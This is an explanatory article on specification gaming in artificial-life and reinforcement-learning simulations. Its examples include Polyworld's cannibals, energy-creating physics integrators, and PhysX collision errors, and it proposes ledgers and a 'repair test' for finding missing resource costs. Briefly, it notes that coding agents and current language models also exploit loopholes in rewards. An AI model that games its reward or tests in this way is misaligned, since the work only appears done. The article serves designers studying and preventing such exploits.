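# Missing resource costs as a source of exploits in open-ended learning environments

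## What resources, costs and exploits are in a simulated world

In artificial life and machine learning, an environment is a program that simulates a world in which agents (simulated creatures, players or traders) act. It stores the world's state, such as where each agent stands, how much food lies on each square and who owns what, and uses a set of rules to compute the next state from the current one and the agents' actions. Many environments also include a score. Researchers use environments to study evolution and markets and to train AI systems. An open-ended environment has no fixed final task, and its designer wants it to keep producing new behaviour for as long as it runs.

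Most environments contain resources, which are things an agent can hold, gain or spend, such as energy, matter, money or computing time. Physical food has to come from somewhere, but a program can create it from nothing. If the designer forgets to write the code that removes food when an agent takes it, the food is free. Agents often end up living on free resources. In Polyworld, an artificial-life world that Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s, newborns came with energy that their parents had not given up, so populations lived off their own offspring.

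### Evolution, reinforcement learning and why both find errors

Designers of such worlds seldom write the agents' behaviour by hand. They leave it to a search procedure, usually evolution or reinforcement learning.

Evolution copies agents with random changes, and some agents leave more copies than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of selecting which agents reproduce. With a fitness function, a formula scores every agent and the program breeds from the high scorers. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. With natural selection, digital organisms have no score or target. They compete for limited resources, such as artificial nutrients, processor time for copying their code or memory to copy it into, and the code of those that reproduce persists.

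In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, called the reward, as the agent acts. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that picks actions based on what the agent observes) so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Developers also train language models partly in this way. For a coding task, the reward may come from hidden tests run on the finished program.

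When selection works by survival, agents need energy to survive and reproduce, so a missing cost that gives an agent extra energy leaves it with more descendants. In reinforcement learning, the extra energy changes behaviour only if reward depends on it, directly or indirectly.

Neither procedure has access to the designer's intent. Training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, whether or not it is a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes of coding agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes the implemented reward from what its designer intended. Lehman and colleagues also observe that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often easier than doing what the measure stands for. One of their contributors, Peter Krcah, bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity got. Some grew into tall towers that never moved.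 He then scored the height of the block that had started nearest the ground, and got long, top-heavy poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

Dharna and colleagues point out that designers make exploits more likely when they leave constraints unwritten because a human player would respect them anyway. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argued that better algorithms make this worse, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong specification, while a weak one would miss it and do roughly what the designer wanted. The problem persists in current language models, which appear in the 2026 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected.

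### Stocks, flows and the ledger

Bookkeeping gives designers a way to look for some of these errors before a search procedure finds them. A stock is the amount of a resource in some place at a given moment: the grass on one patch, say, or the energy in one sheep. Flows change stocks, and over any step of the simulation

$$\text{new stock} = \text{old stock} + \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}.$$

A source is a declared place where a resource enters the world, and a sink is a declared place where it leaves. A transfer moves it between stocks, so it counts as outflow for the giver and inflow for the receiver. When one adds up all the stocks the transfers cancel, which leaves

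$$\text{change in the total} = \text{sources} - \text{sinks}.$$

This is an accounting invariant, a statement about stocks and flows that must hold at every step. Checking it requires a ledger that records every change in every stock and the source, sink or transfer that caused it.

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a world where the agents are language models that shut down when they run out of energy. Correctly solved jobs are the source of energy. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent generates drains energy, and larger models use more per token. Idling drains an additional flat 10 units. Donations between agents are transfers, and no agent can donate more than it has.

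Each resource in a simulation has to be tracked separately. NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based models, comes with an equation-based predator model that adds births to the stock of sheep at each step and subtracts deaths. This accounts for every change in the number of sheep, but only a separate record of energy could show whether a birth used any. Artificial-life researchers have often not kept such a record. Dorin and Korb (2007) complained in *Building Virtual Ecosystems from Artificial Chemistry* that virtual organisms rarely took matter from their surroundings to build their bodies, and that they often died but rarely decomposed.

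Conservation, costs and caps are easy to confuse, but a world can have any one of them without the other two. Conservation means nothing appears or vanishes without being declared. A cost means an action uses something up. A cap means a stock cannot exceed a limit.

The optimisation program in *Massively-concurrent Agent-based Evolutionary Computing* (2015) strictly conserves energy. Parents supply a newborn's energy, and the winner of a fight takes energy from the loser. Breeding therefore reduces the parents' energy but not the world's total. But a world can also conserve energy if walking uses none, so conservation does not guarantee that any particular action reduces an agent's energy.

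The reverse happens in NetLogo's *Wolf Sheep Predation*, a standard teaching model. A wolf loses one unit of energy per step. The code in EduTech Wiki's *NetLogo Wolf Sheep Predation model* shows that a wolf gains a fixed amount of energy from eating a sheep, however much the sheep had left, so almost every kill creates or destroys energy. Even so, NetLogo describes the version with growing grass as generally stable. A breach of conservation is a reason to investigate, but agents can't necessarily survive by exploiting it.

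A cost limits behavior only if running out of the resource has consequences. The same model has a simpler version without growing grass, in which sheep never die from lack of energy. Its code still halves a sheep's energy at every birth, but this doesn't limit how much the sheep reproduce.

A cap on the number of agents limits population growth without making fast reproduction use more resources. In an early Polyworld run, agents that circled the edge of the world reproduced until they reached the maximum number the program allowed. They filled the available places, which kept agents with other habits from reproducing.

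### A grazing world, with and without its costs

In *Creating Agent-Based Models*, a textbook chapter, Wilensky and Rand build a grazing world one rule at a time. At first, sheep wander without using energy. Then each step uses one unit of energy, and since every sheep starts with 100 units and has nothing to eat, they all die on step 101. Next, a sheep that eats gains one unit and the patch under it loses one. Finally, every patch regrows 0.1 units per step up to a cap of 10, and the sheep persist.

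A variant with rounder numbers shows the effect of each use of energy. The meadow has 1,000 patches, all full at 10 units of grass, and 100 sheep with 50 units of energy each. In each step, a sheep eats 2 units of grass, if its patch has them, and gains 2 units of energy. It uses 0.5 units of energy to move and 0.5 for metabolism, the upkeep of its body, and dies if it doesn't have enough. At 100 units of energy, it splits into two sheep with 50 each. Regrowth is the only source of new grass, and it supplies at most 100 units per step across the whole meadow.

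These rules put a ceiling on the herd. Over $T$ steps the sheep cannot pay out more than the 15,000 units present at the start plus the $100T$ that can grow, and each sheep pays 1 per step, so

$$\text{average herd} \le 100 + \frac{15{,}000}{T}.$$

Over 1,500 steps the average cannot exceed 110 sheep. The herd may temporarily grow larger than the grass can sustain while it eats down the standing grass, but starvation then shrinks it. In a similar NetLogo model, *Rabbits Grass Weeds*, the rabbit population swings up and down and then settles in a narrow range.

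The second world runs the same code without the line that removes grass from a patch when a sheep eats. The first step in both worlds, with each sheep on its own patch, is as follows.

| | Eating removes grass | Eating leaves the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Grass at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Eating | −200 | 0 |
| Regrowth | +10 | 0 |
| Sheep energy at the start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Eating | +200 | +200 |
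| Moving and metabolism | −100 | −100 |
| Total at the end | 14,910 | 15,100 |
| Total that the source and sink allow | 14,910 | 14,900 |

The sheep are in the same condition in both columns. Someone watching only the herd would notice nothing yet, but the ledger is already off by 200 units. (Wilensky and Rand suggest a rough version of this check, which is to suspect a bug in the eating code if the sheep gain energy while no grass regrows.) From then on, every sheep nets one unit per step and splits every 50 steps, so the herd reaches 102,400 after 500 steps and about 105 million after 1,000.

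Other omissions do less damage. If only the energy use for moving is left out, each sheep uses 0.5 energy per step, and the herd's long-run limit wrongly rises from 100 to 200, but growth is still bounded. If metabolism uses no energy either, the sheep gain energy but never lose it. The herd then grows without limit, but only by one or two sheep per step, because regrowth still limits the food. Growth is explosive only if each additional sheep can gain something without taking anything from the others.

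Something close to this happens in the grassless version of *Wolf Sheep Predation*, where sheep don't eat, lose no energy by moving, and breed at a fixed rate. In one run described on EduTech Wiki, there were 180,000 sheep and 3,600 wolves after 450 steps. The number of wolves then passed 100,000 and they ate all the sheep. By step 775, only grass remained.

### Exploits and the repair test

An exploit is a behaviour that scores or survives well under the rules as written, but in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for much the same thing. They count the choice of environment as part of the specification, so a missing rule in the world is a specification flaw, just as a badly chosen reward is. An exploit is unbounded if its gain grows for as long as the agent repeats it. Krcah's toppling poles gained height only once per trial, limited by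 the length of the pole, whereas the sheep gain at every step because grazing does not deplete the grass.

A free loop is a repeatable sequence of actions that leaves the agent with more of some resource and less of none. A sheep that repeatedly steps, eats and uses energy is in a free loop if eating doesn't reduce the grass. Living on a legitimate source can look the same to the agent, since a lone sheep in the balanced meadow also gains energy while the grass grows back behind it. But there, regrowth supplies at most 100 units per step however many sheep graze, and designers can see this limit in the ledger. They can sometimes prove from the rules alone that a world has no free loops.

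A cost is missing when the rules grant a gain without the matching loss of resources that the designer's own model of the world would require. Whether a cost is missing therefore depends on what the designer is modelling. NetLogo recommends the grassless version for modelling species that have more food than they can use, such as two bacterial strains sharing a petri dish. Free food is a fair simplification there, but in a model of a meadow the same rule would leave out a cost.

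A weakness of the definition is that almost any gain can be described as a missing cost once someone knows how it was achieved. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. One could say that it gained height without the cost of lifting the block, which would sound reasonable but explain nothing. Lehman and colleagues warn of a related bias, in which people overestimate how predictable an outcome was after they have seen it.

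The repair test is meant to give the label a more definite meaning. It adds the missing cost, changes nothing else, and checks whether the exploit ends. The tester should name the resource and the amount beforehand, and should rerun the evolution or training, since the old agents may simply be stuck in their habits. The sheep exploit passes the test, because the population ceiling of about 100 returns once eating removes grass again. A limit of 10,000 sheep would also have stopped the explosion, but eating would still not have used up any grass. The Lego arm exploit very probably fails the test, because a cost for effort would make flipping the block even more attractive compared with grasping and lifting it. That task needed a fuller description of a stacked block, for instance one requiring its top face to be above its bottom face.

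Setting the size of the penalty beforehand matters because a large enough penalty will stop nearly any behaviour. In early experiments with battles in the video game *StarCraft II*, the learning agents left the area where they could control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought rather well, and the agents collected the reward. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent the handover. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had penalised it instead, the case would have counted as a flaw in the reward, so the category in their scheme depends on which repair someone happened to choose. The repair test gives a firmer answer. It classifies the case as a hole in the boundary, even though a penalty might have closed it, because the designers had not imagined that an agent could hand over its army and so had no penalty in mind for doing so.

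It is often unclear from past cases which change stopped an exploit. In a hide-and-seek world with no outer edge, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the playing area and a penalty for going outside it, and the running stopped. Because they made both changes together, the account does not show whether the penalty alone would have been enough.

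## Offspring that cost their parents nothing

Polyworld's organisms live on a flat plane where food grows in random spots. Each has a small neural network for a brain, which takes in a strip of coloured pixels showing what lies ahead and controls whether the organism eats, mates, fights, moves or turns. All of these actions use energy, and so does running the brain (Yaeger, *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, 1994). Two organisms have a child if they overlap and both activate their mating neuron strongly enough. An attack also requires overlap, but only one organism has to start it.

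Yaeger gave every organism two stores of energy, health-energy and food-value-energy. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but being attacked drains only health-energy. An organism whose health-energy reaches zero dies and becomes food that contains all of its remaining food-value-energy.

In early versions of Polyworld, parents used no energy to produce a child, but the program still gave each newborn a good supply. Children therefore became "an excellent energy source", as Yaeger wrote in later notes to his Polyworld videos. Organisms settled in one place, where they mated with each other, fought, killed each other and ate the dead. Yaeger named them the indolent cannibals. For a while he got no other kind of population, and he began to worry.

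After his repair, each parent gives up a fraction of the energy it has left when it has a child. A gene sets that fraction, and the child starts life with the sum of the two contributions.

### What a colony gains from each child

Let $E$ be the energy of a newborn, $r$ the fraction of it that the colony recovers by killing and eating the child, $c$ the two parents' combined contribution, and $k$ the energy that the mating, killing and eating use up. The colony's gain per child is

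$$g = rE - c - k,$$

and it falls to zero when the contribution reaches

$$c^{*} = rE - k.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $E = 100$, $r = 0.6$ and $k = 10$. If the parents contribute nothing, the colony gains 50 units per child and can repeat this indefinitely, which makes it a free loop (the section on proofs gives its matrix form). The gain falls to zero when the parents contribute 50 units in total, or 25 each.

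At a contribution of 60, the program would still create 40 units of energy at every birth, but a colony that ate its children would lose 10 units per child. A designer could therefore stop the behaviour without making parents supply all of a child's energy. But this fix would soon fail if the organisms evolved to waste less. With $r = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the break-even contribution rises to 85, so at a contribution of 60 the colony gains 25 units per child.

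Yaeger's repair is safer because it ties the newborn's energy to what the parents give. Setting $E = c$ gives

$$g = -(1-r)c - k,$$

which is negative however well the organisms eat, since they can't recover more than the whole child.

A partial fix can be weak. If the program adds a top-up $s$ to the parents' contribution, the gain becomes $rs - (1-r)c - k$. For the more efficient colony above, a top-up of only 20 units keeps the gain positive until the parents contribute 130. Raising their contribution has little effect because they recover 90% of it when they eat the child.

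Individual cannibals can still do well after a full repair. An organism that eats another organism's child gains energy that it didn't supply. But the child's parents gave up at least as much energy, so a colony can't live on cannibalism alone.

Polyworld's rule for dead bodies could, in principle, again let parents gain energy by eating their offspring, because the person running the simulation can set a minimum for the energy in a body. If two parents give a child 8 units and the minimum is 40, the child's death creates 32 units. With the first set of numbers, eating the body returns 24 units, a net gain of 6. Yaeger reported no organisms that did this, but anyone who copies his repair should keep the minimum below the smallest contribution that the genes allow.

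If each birth takes a fraction of the parent's resources, the parent also never runs out. A parent that starts with 100 units and gives up half at each birth loses 50, then 25, then 12.5. It can keep having children, each starting with less than the last, and evolution will select against this only if the poor start kills them.

### What Yaeger saw after the repair

Yaeger's accounts differ on how completely the cannibals disappeared. In 1994, he wrote that balancing the energy had reduced them to an occasional flare-up near the corners of the world, where organisms with poor motor skills tended to collect, sometimes for a long time. In the later Polyworld notes, he wrote that he still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms, but never again the static cannibal populations. Both accounts can be true, since a flare-up in one corner is much smaller than a whole population that has stopped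 moving, but the notes alone make the repair sound more complete than it was.

The sources also differ on why the organisms stayed put. According to the 1994 paper, the main benefit was a ready supply of mates. Yaeger had tested this by removing the food that dead organisms leave behind, and the colonies still emerged. For the same reason, *PolyWorld*, the text of a 1993 talk, calls "cannibal" something of a misnomer, and it doesn't mention free energy. The video notes put more weight on energy. They still describe the organisms as lazy maters, but attribute this to rules that made both mates and energy too easy to find.

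The experiment without corpses doesn't rule out free births as a cause of the colonies. Yaeger didn't specify whether he ran it before or after the repair. If he ran it before, every newborn still arrived with free energy that it could live on and use for mating, so removing the corpses would have eliminated only one way to exploit that energy. If he ran it after, easy access to mates is enough by itself to produce some colonies, which would fit the flare-ups in the corners.

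This result only partly passes the repair test. The static populations disappeared when births began to use the parents' energy, but some clustering remained, which seems to have had another cause. The test wasn't controlled, because Yaeger was changing the code almost continuously, including the design of the brains. He also remarked that whole species had emerged with and without various errors in the code. Still, the cannibals had been the only population he could get, and after the change they never came back. The energy requirement is the most likely reason for so large a difference.

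The 1994 version of Polyworld had a gauge that could help to find such errors. It plots

$$\frac{\text{food energy in} - \text{food energy out}}{\text{food energy in} + \text{food energy out}},$$

which should approach zero if the world conserves energy. If only grown food counts as energy in, and the organisms use 150 units for every 100 that grow, the gauge settles at −0.2. A lasting negative value would then point to an undeclared source, such as the newborns' gift.

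### Energy from suffocation

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of exploits, includes Yaeger's cannibals. The entry is mainly about children as food and treats mates as a way to produce more children. The list also describes a game about evolution in which creatures could "gain energy by suffocating themselves" until the programmer stopped this. It attributes the quotation to a development log that Schumacher posted on 4 October 2018. The log is for *Species: Artificial Life, Real Evolution*, whose developer is called Quasar in Revolutionary Games' *Devblog #5* (2016).

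Another copy of the list gives the same title and reference to Schumacher, but describes a sedentary species that bred children in order to eat them. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the description matches the entry on Yaeger's cannibals nearly word for word. The game is therefore not a second known case of edible offspring.

It is unclear from the developer's remark where the suffocating creatures got their energy. A sign error could have turned a loss into a gain, or a rule about breathing might have added energy without taking it from anywhere. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether a resource cost was missing or, if so, what it was.

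### Experiments that change the price of a birth

In 2022, Quasar made births in *Species* require considerably more resources, and had the impression that one species was now less likely to outcompete all the others, although the same version also changed many other things.

Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, varied the resource cost of reproduction more systematically. He built on Sugarscape, a model in which agents forage on a grid of renewing resources. His agents run short programs made of instructions to look around, move or reproduce. To reproduce, a parent needs a free cell for the child and a certain surplus of resources, which it then loses. Besides this birth cost, Stevenson varied the probability $p$ that an attempt to reproduce succeeds and the number of instructions an agent can carry out per turn, from one to six. Each run started with 400 random programs and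 generally lasted 10,000 or 50,000 generations.

Starvation is the only cause of death in this world, so the growth of new food should set the carrying capacity, the number of agents the world can support in the long run. As births took more resources from the parent, populations used the food less efficiently, especially if their agents could carry out only a few instructions per turn. When agents could carry out only one instruction per turn and births took any resources at all, the winning programs reproduced once and then moved repeatedly to forage. Over time, these programs grew to include more moves until they filled the available memory.

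When reproduction used none of the parent's resources and every permitted attempt succeeded, the population settled well above the carrying capacity, which is the number of agents the food can keep alive from one step to the next. The population could exceed this number because the successful agents reproduced and died within their first turn.

The strategy works even if agents don't eat their offspring, as long as each agent replaces itself before it starves. If each attempt to reproduce succeeds with probability $p$, an agent that makes one attempt and then dies leaves $p$ children on average, so its line keeps up its numbers only if $p = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, the line would halve every turn. That probably explains why Stevenson found the strategy only where births were certain and took no resources from the parent. Making births uncertain would also end the strategy, so the fact that requiring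 resources ends it doesn't prove that this requirement was the only thing missing.

Because foraging well no longer made any difference in this world, selection favoured programs that were less likely to be damaged by copying. In a run with two instructions per turn, the program "reproduce, move" dominated for about 20,000 generations. Longer programs then displaced it, although they began with the same two instructions and the organisms carrying them died before reaching the rest. The extra code helped because each mutation changed one random place in the program, so it was less likely to hit the first two instructions in a longer program. When Stevenson let every instruction mutate independently, the advantage disappeared.

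The rule that decides who may reproduce matters, as well as the amount of resources that reproduction uses. Pichler's (2009) doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, compared several such rules, including ones based on an energy threshold and on lifetime. The choice of rule affected how diverse the evolved strategies were, and a mechanism he called the depot produced the most diversity. Changing the supply of energy or the density of obstacles had hardly any effect. Pichler also found that linking reproduction closely to survival can close off paths that evolution might otherwise take. Designers who want an open-ended environment therefore have a reason to try several ways of deducting resources for births, since two rules that both account for those resources correctly may produce quite different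 amounts of variety.

### What a population cap does when births are cheap

Polyworld limits the number of organisms to keep computation manageable. Once the population reaches the limit, a mating pair can have a child only if another organism has died. Organisms that mate often are more likely to have a child when a place opens.

If 30 organisms in a world capped at 300 try to mate ten times as often as the other 270, they make 300 of every 570 attempts. They therefore get about 53% of the new places with 10% of the population. If producing a child takes no energy, they only need to keep trying to mate, whereas a high energy requirement would make them find enough food for all these births.

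The edge runners, which took over one of Yaeger's early worlds, were well suited to this competition. They circled the edge of the world, feeding on runners that had died along the way, and met mates by changing speed, turning round or stopping. Later in the same simulation, according to the Polyworld notes, they evolved to run for most of their lives and then stop near the end to have three or four offspring with others that came past. Even Yaeger's repair would do little to discourage this habit, because an organism about to die has little other use for its remaining energy.

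Requiring parents to give up resources for each birth might have slowed the takeover, but it probably wouldn't have ended edge running. Agents would still have found both food and mates at the edge, and Yaeger also saw a form of the behaviour persist along internal barriers.

The cap may also have helped the cannibals. In a full world, killing a neighbour opens a place for a newborn, and the killer already has possible mates nearby. Killing would therefore benefit the killer even when corpses contain no food, although Yaeger didn't propose this explanation.

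A population can stay at its maximum without anything being wrong. This also happened in a later run, whose organisms foraged, swarmed and behaved in too many ways for Yaeger to summarize. But a count stuck at 300 looks the same whether the program is refusing one birth per step or a thousand. A designer can tell these cases apart by logging every refused birth, along with how much energy each newborn received and where that energy came from.

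## Energy created by errors in simulated physics

Polyworld's free energy came from a rule about births, which a careful reader of the code could have spotted. A simulation of moving bodies can create energy even when every rule is correct, because the program only approximates the motion that the rules imply.

Real motion is continuous, but a computer simulates it in jumps called time steps. At each step, a physics engine (the part of a simulator that moves bodies and handles their collisions) calculates the force on every body, then updates the speeds and then the positions. The calculation leaves out any change in the forces before the next step. Shorter steps follow the true motion more closely but need more computing time, so designers have a reason to make them as long as they can.

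### How a time step can add energy

The error is easiest to see for a weight on a spring. Let $x$ be the weight's displacement, $v$ its speed and $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second, so that $\omega = 10$ means about 1.6 swings per second. The spring accelerates the weight by $-\omega^2 x$, and the energy per unit of mass, which should never change, is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2\right).$$

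The simplest way to take a step of length $h$ is the explicit Euler method, which computes both new values from the old ones:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy after the step is then

$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right].$$

When one multiplies this out, the two terms containing $x_n v_n$ cancel and the rest add up to

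$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n.$$

Every step adds energy, wherever the weight is in its swing. On a suitably scaled plot of velocity against position, the weight should travel around a circle, but each step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight with $\omega = 10$ gains 1% in energy per step, and after 100 steps it has about 2.7 times its original energy. A weight moving three times as fast, with $\omega = 30$, gains 9% per step and has about 5,500 times its original energy after the same number of steps.

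Drag can hide the error. If the water slows the weight by an extra acceleration of $-\gamma v$, the long-run factor per step becomes $1 + h^2\omega^2 - h\gamma$, and the energy grows only if

$$h\omega^2 > \gamma.$$

For $\gamma = 4$ per second and the same step, the threshold is $\omega = 20$. Slower movements die away, but not as fast as they should.

A small change to the method prevents the steady growth. The semi-implicit Euler method updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the position, so $x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_{n+1}$. It needs no extra computation, and it keeps $E - \tfrac{1}{2}h\omega^2 xv$ exactly constant. Since $\omega|xv|$ can't exceed $E$, the energy fluctuates but never differs from that constant by more than a fraction $h\omega/2$ of its current value.

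The table gives the energy after 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, for a weight that starts with 1 unit.

| Frequency $\omega$ | Explicit Euler, no drag | Explicit Euler, drag of 4 | Semi-implicit Euler, no drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.05 | at most 1.11 |
| 20 | 51 | about 1 | at most 1.22 |
| 30 | 5,500 | about 130 | at most 1.35 |
| Exact motion, any of these | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The limits in the last column hold after a million steps as well as after 100. Semi-implicit Euler is a symplectic method, so it preserves areas on the plot of speed against position, and its path there can't spiral steadily outwards in this way. The limits fail if the step is so large that $h\omega$ reaches 2, which here means $\omega = 200$, and above that the energy explodes under this method too.

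### Twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers

In 1994, Karl Sims published work on evolving simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks controlling the forces at the joints. He scored swimming creatures by their speed. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion, according to Lehman and colleagues. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the method's accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

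The drag column of the table suggests why ordinary swimming hadn't revealed the problem to Sims. A limb isn't a spring, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to it, but in both cases the error grows much faster with frequency than the drag does. Small parts were probably useful because they can change direction quickly. In Sims's world, a muscle's strength was proportional to its cross-section and a part's mass to its volume, so a part half as long, wide and deep could accelerate at least twice as fast.

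Using muscles consumed no resource in Sims's simulation, which only capped their strength. The twitching swimmers therefore got around that cap rather than an existing resource cost. Their exploit still counts as a case of a missing cost because, in the mechanics Sims was modelling, a body gains energy only if a force does work on it, and the swimmers gained some of their energy without such work.

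The simulator that Sims eventually published used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which samples the forces at several points within a step, estimates the error and shortens the step if the error is too large. With this method, rapid twitching uses more computing time instead of producing more energy. Even the classic fixed-step Runge-Kutta method of the same order would lose only about 0.1% of the spring's energy over 100 steps at $\omega = 30$. After Sims patched his simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, including paddling and snake-like swimming. He still rewarded speed, so this is good evidence that the twitching had depended on the extra energy.

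Creatures that Sims bred for jumping exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air if the corners of two of their own body parts touched in a certain way. Tracking momentum would have exposed this at once, because two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so a creature can't move its centre of mass by hitting itself. Sims corrected this fault as well. His website, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, still has a video of outtakes showing the creatures' unexpected ways of cheating.

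A few years later, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt the system with a commercial physics engine and time steps of 0.05 seconds. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that they limited the forces at the joints, but that creatures still evolved whose movements were too violent for the engine. Errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. The engine usually issued warnings before this happened, so the program counted them and stopped any trial with too many warnings or with implausibly high speeds.

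This makes an explosion useless to a creature, but it doesn't stop the simulator from creating energy. A creature that gained a little energy at each step without setting off the warnings would have passed both checks. Taylor and Massey found weaknesses in every engine they tried, and thought that evolution would almost inevitably encounter them.

### Bodies pushed out of the floor

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of each time step based on the number of cells in the body. It gave longer steps to bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable.

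The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulation's time steps long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The engine then pushed these cells out with an upward force, and the robots used this free energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

The spring calculation also shows where such energy can come from. Suppose the engine represents the floor as a spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes only on bodies below the surface. A body of mass $m$, falling at speed $v$, may be just above the floor at one step and up to $vh$ below it at the next. It should have lost energy while compressing the spring, but no force acted on it during the step. The spring nevertheless pushes it out, which gives it up to

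$$\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2 = h^2\omega^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{k}{m}.$$

This is the same factor of $h^2\omega^2$ as before. Doubling the time step quadruples the largest possible gain, so a robot that can lengthen its own time step has a strong incentive to do so.

Cheney's team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. In the spring model, all three changes make the condition $h\omega^2 > \gamma$ harder to meet, since damping raises $\gamma$ and the other two reduce $h$. It is unclear which of them the team needed. To avoid the problem altogether, a designer can keep the time step constant, or at least ensure that nothing an agent controls can lengthen it.

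Current robot simulators can produce much larger jolts. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot putting a 10-gram can in a basket. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift a kilogram by about 24 centimetres.

The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine. When it measured the distance between two bodies, PhysX treated very small triangles as if they had no area, and the thin wall of the basket contained such triangles. It therefore reported that the can and the basket overlapped, typically by 21.5 millimetres, when they didn't touch at all. It then removed the whole overlap in one step, which requires a speed of

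$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s}.$$

In the recorded cases, the can's velocity typically changed by 4.36 metres per second.

Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in 300 positions in the basket without a robot. In PhysX, it flew out in 91% of them. In MuJoCo, an engine designed for robotics that corrects overlaps over many steps, it flew out in 5%, but this rose to 42% when they made MuJoCo correct overlaps faster. Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed how often it flew out in PhysX. Its typical exit speed fell only from 8.8 to 6.9 metres per second, so the heavier can left with about six times as much energy. A heavy object can therefore gain more energy from the error than a light one, even though the robot supplies none of it in either case.

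Reducing the faulty threshold that caused the false ejections worked better than limiting how fast PhysX could separate bodies. The limit slowed the cans down, but when the researchers left it on for whole trials, it also interfered with legitimate contacts, and one robot model's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. With the reduced threshold, the same model succeeded in 98 of 100 trials across five tasks with thin-walled containers, up from 89, and the false ejections disappeared.

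These robots hadn't learned to exploit the error. It usually made them fail, though an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket.

By contrast, agents did learn to exploit contact and force rules in OpenAI's hide-and-seek world. Seekers climbed onto a box, took hold of it and rode it over to the hiders' shelter. The designers had let agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't on the ground. A person standing on a real box can't drag it like this, because their feet push back on it as hard as their hands pull. The simulation had no such opposing force, so the agent and the box gained momentum from nowhere. A shorter time step wouldn't have helped, since the rules themselves left that force out.

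Seekers in the same world also found they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders used faults in the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area. This deprived the seekers of a tool through a sink the designers hadn't declared, though it gave the hiders no energy.

### Falling towers and an overflowing number

Some exploits look like free energy even though the simulator conserves energy. When Sims scored creatures by their average speed over ten seconds on land, the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving.

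A creature that the program builds as an upright tower starts with real potential energy, which it converts into motion as it falls. It never had to do the work of standing up. The free energy entered before the trial began, much like the energy of Polyworld's newborns, so a more accurate physics engine would not have removed it.

The gain is also bounded. If a tower 10 metres tall topples without sliding, its centre moves about 5 metres, which adds 0.5 metres per second to its average speed over the ten seconds. It can fall only once per trial, whereas the twitching swimmers gained energy for as long as they twitched. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle, with friction and muscles switched off, until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then starting to measure its speed.

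Zhou and colleagues found that physics errors also created energy in LIBERO, a set of robot tasks. In 650 of its 2,000 stored starting positions, objects were partly inside the floor or table, and MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. However, LIBERO in effect already had a settling period like the one Sims introduced, so the objects came to rest before the robot acted and the scores hardly changed.

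In 1997, Robert Feldt encountered a different kind of error while evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. Almost immediately, the programs got nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They had evolved to create a force so large that the computer could no longer store the number, which rolled over to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so these violent landings were scored as gentle.

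This was a measurement fault, and it fails the repair test because a penalty on each unit of braking force would also have come to zero, however high Feldt set it. The calculation needed a number format that could hold the true force, or a check that rejected an overflow.

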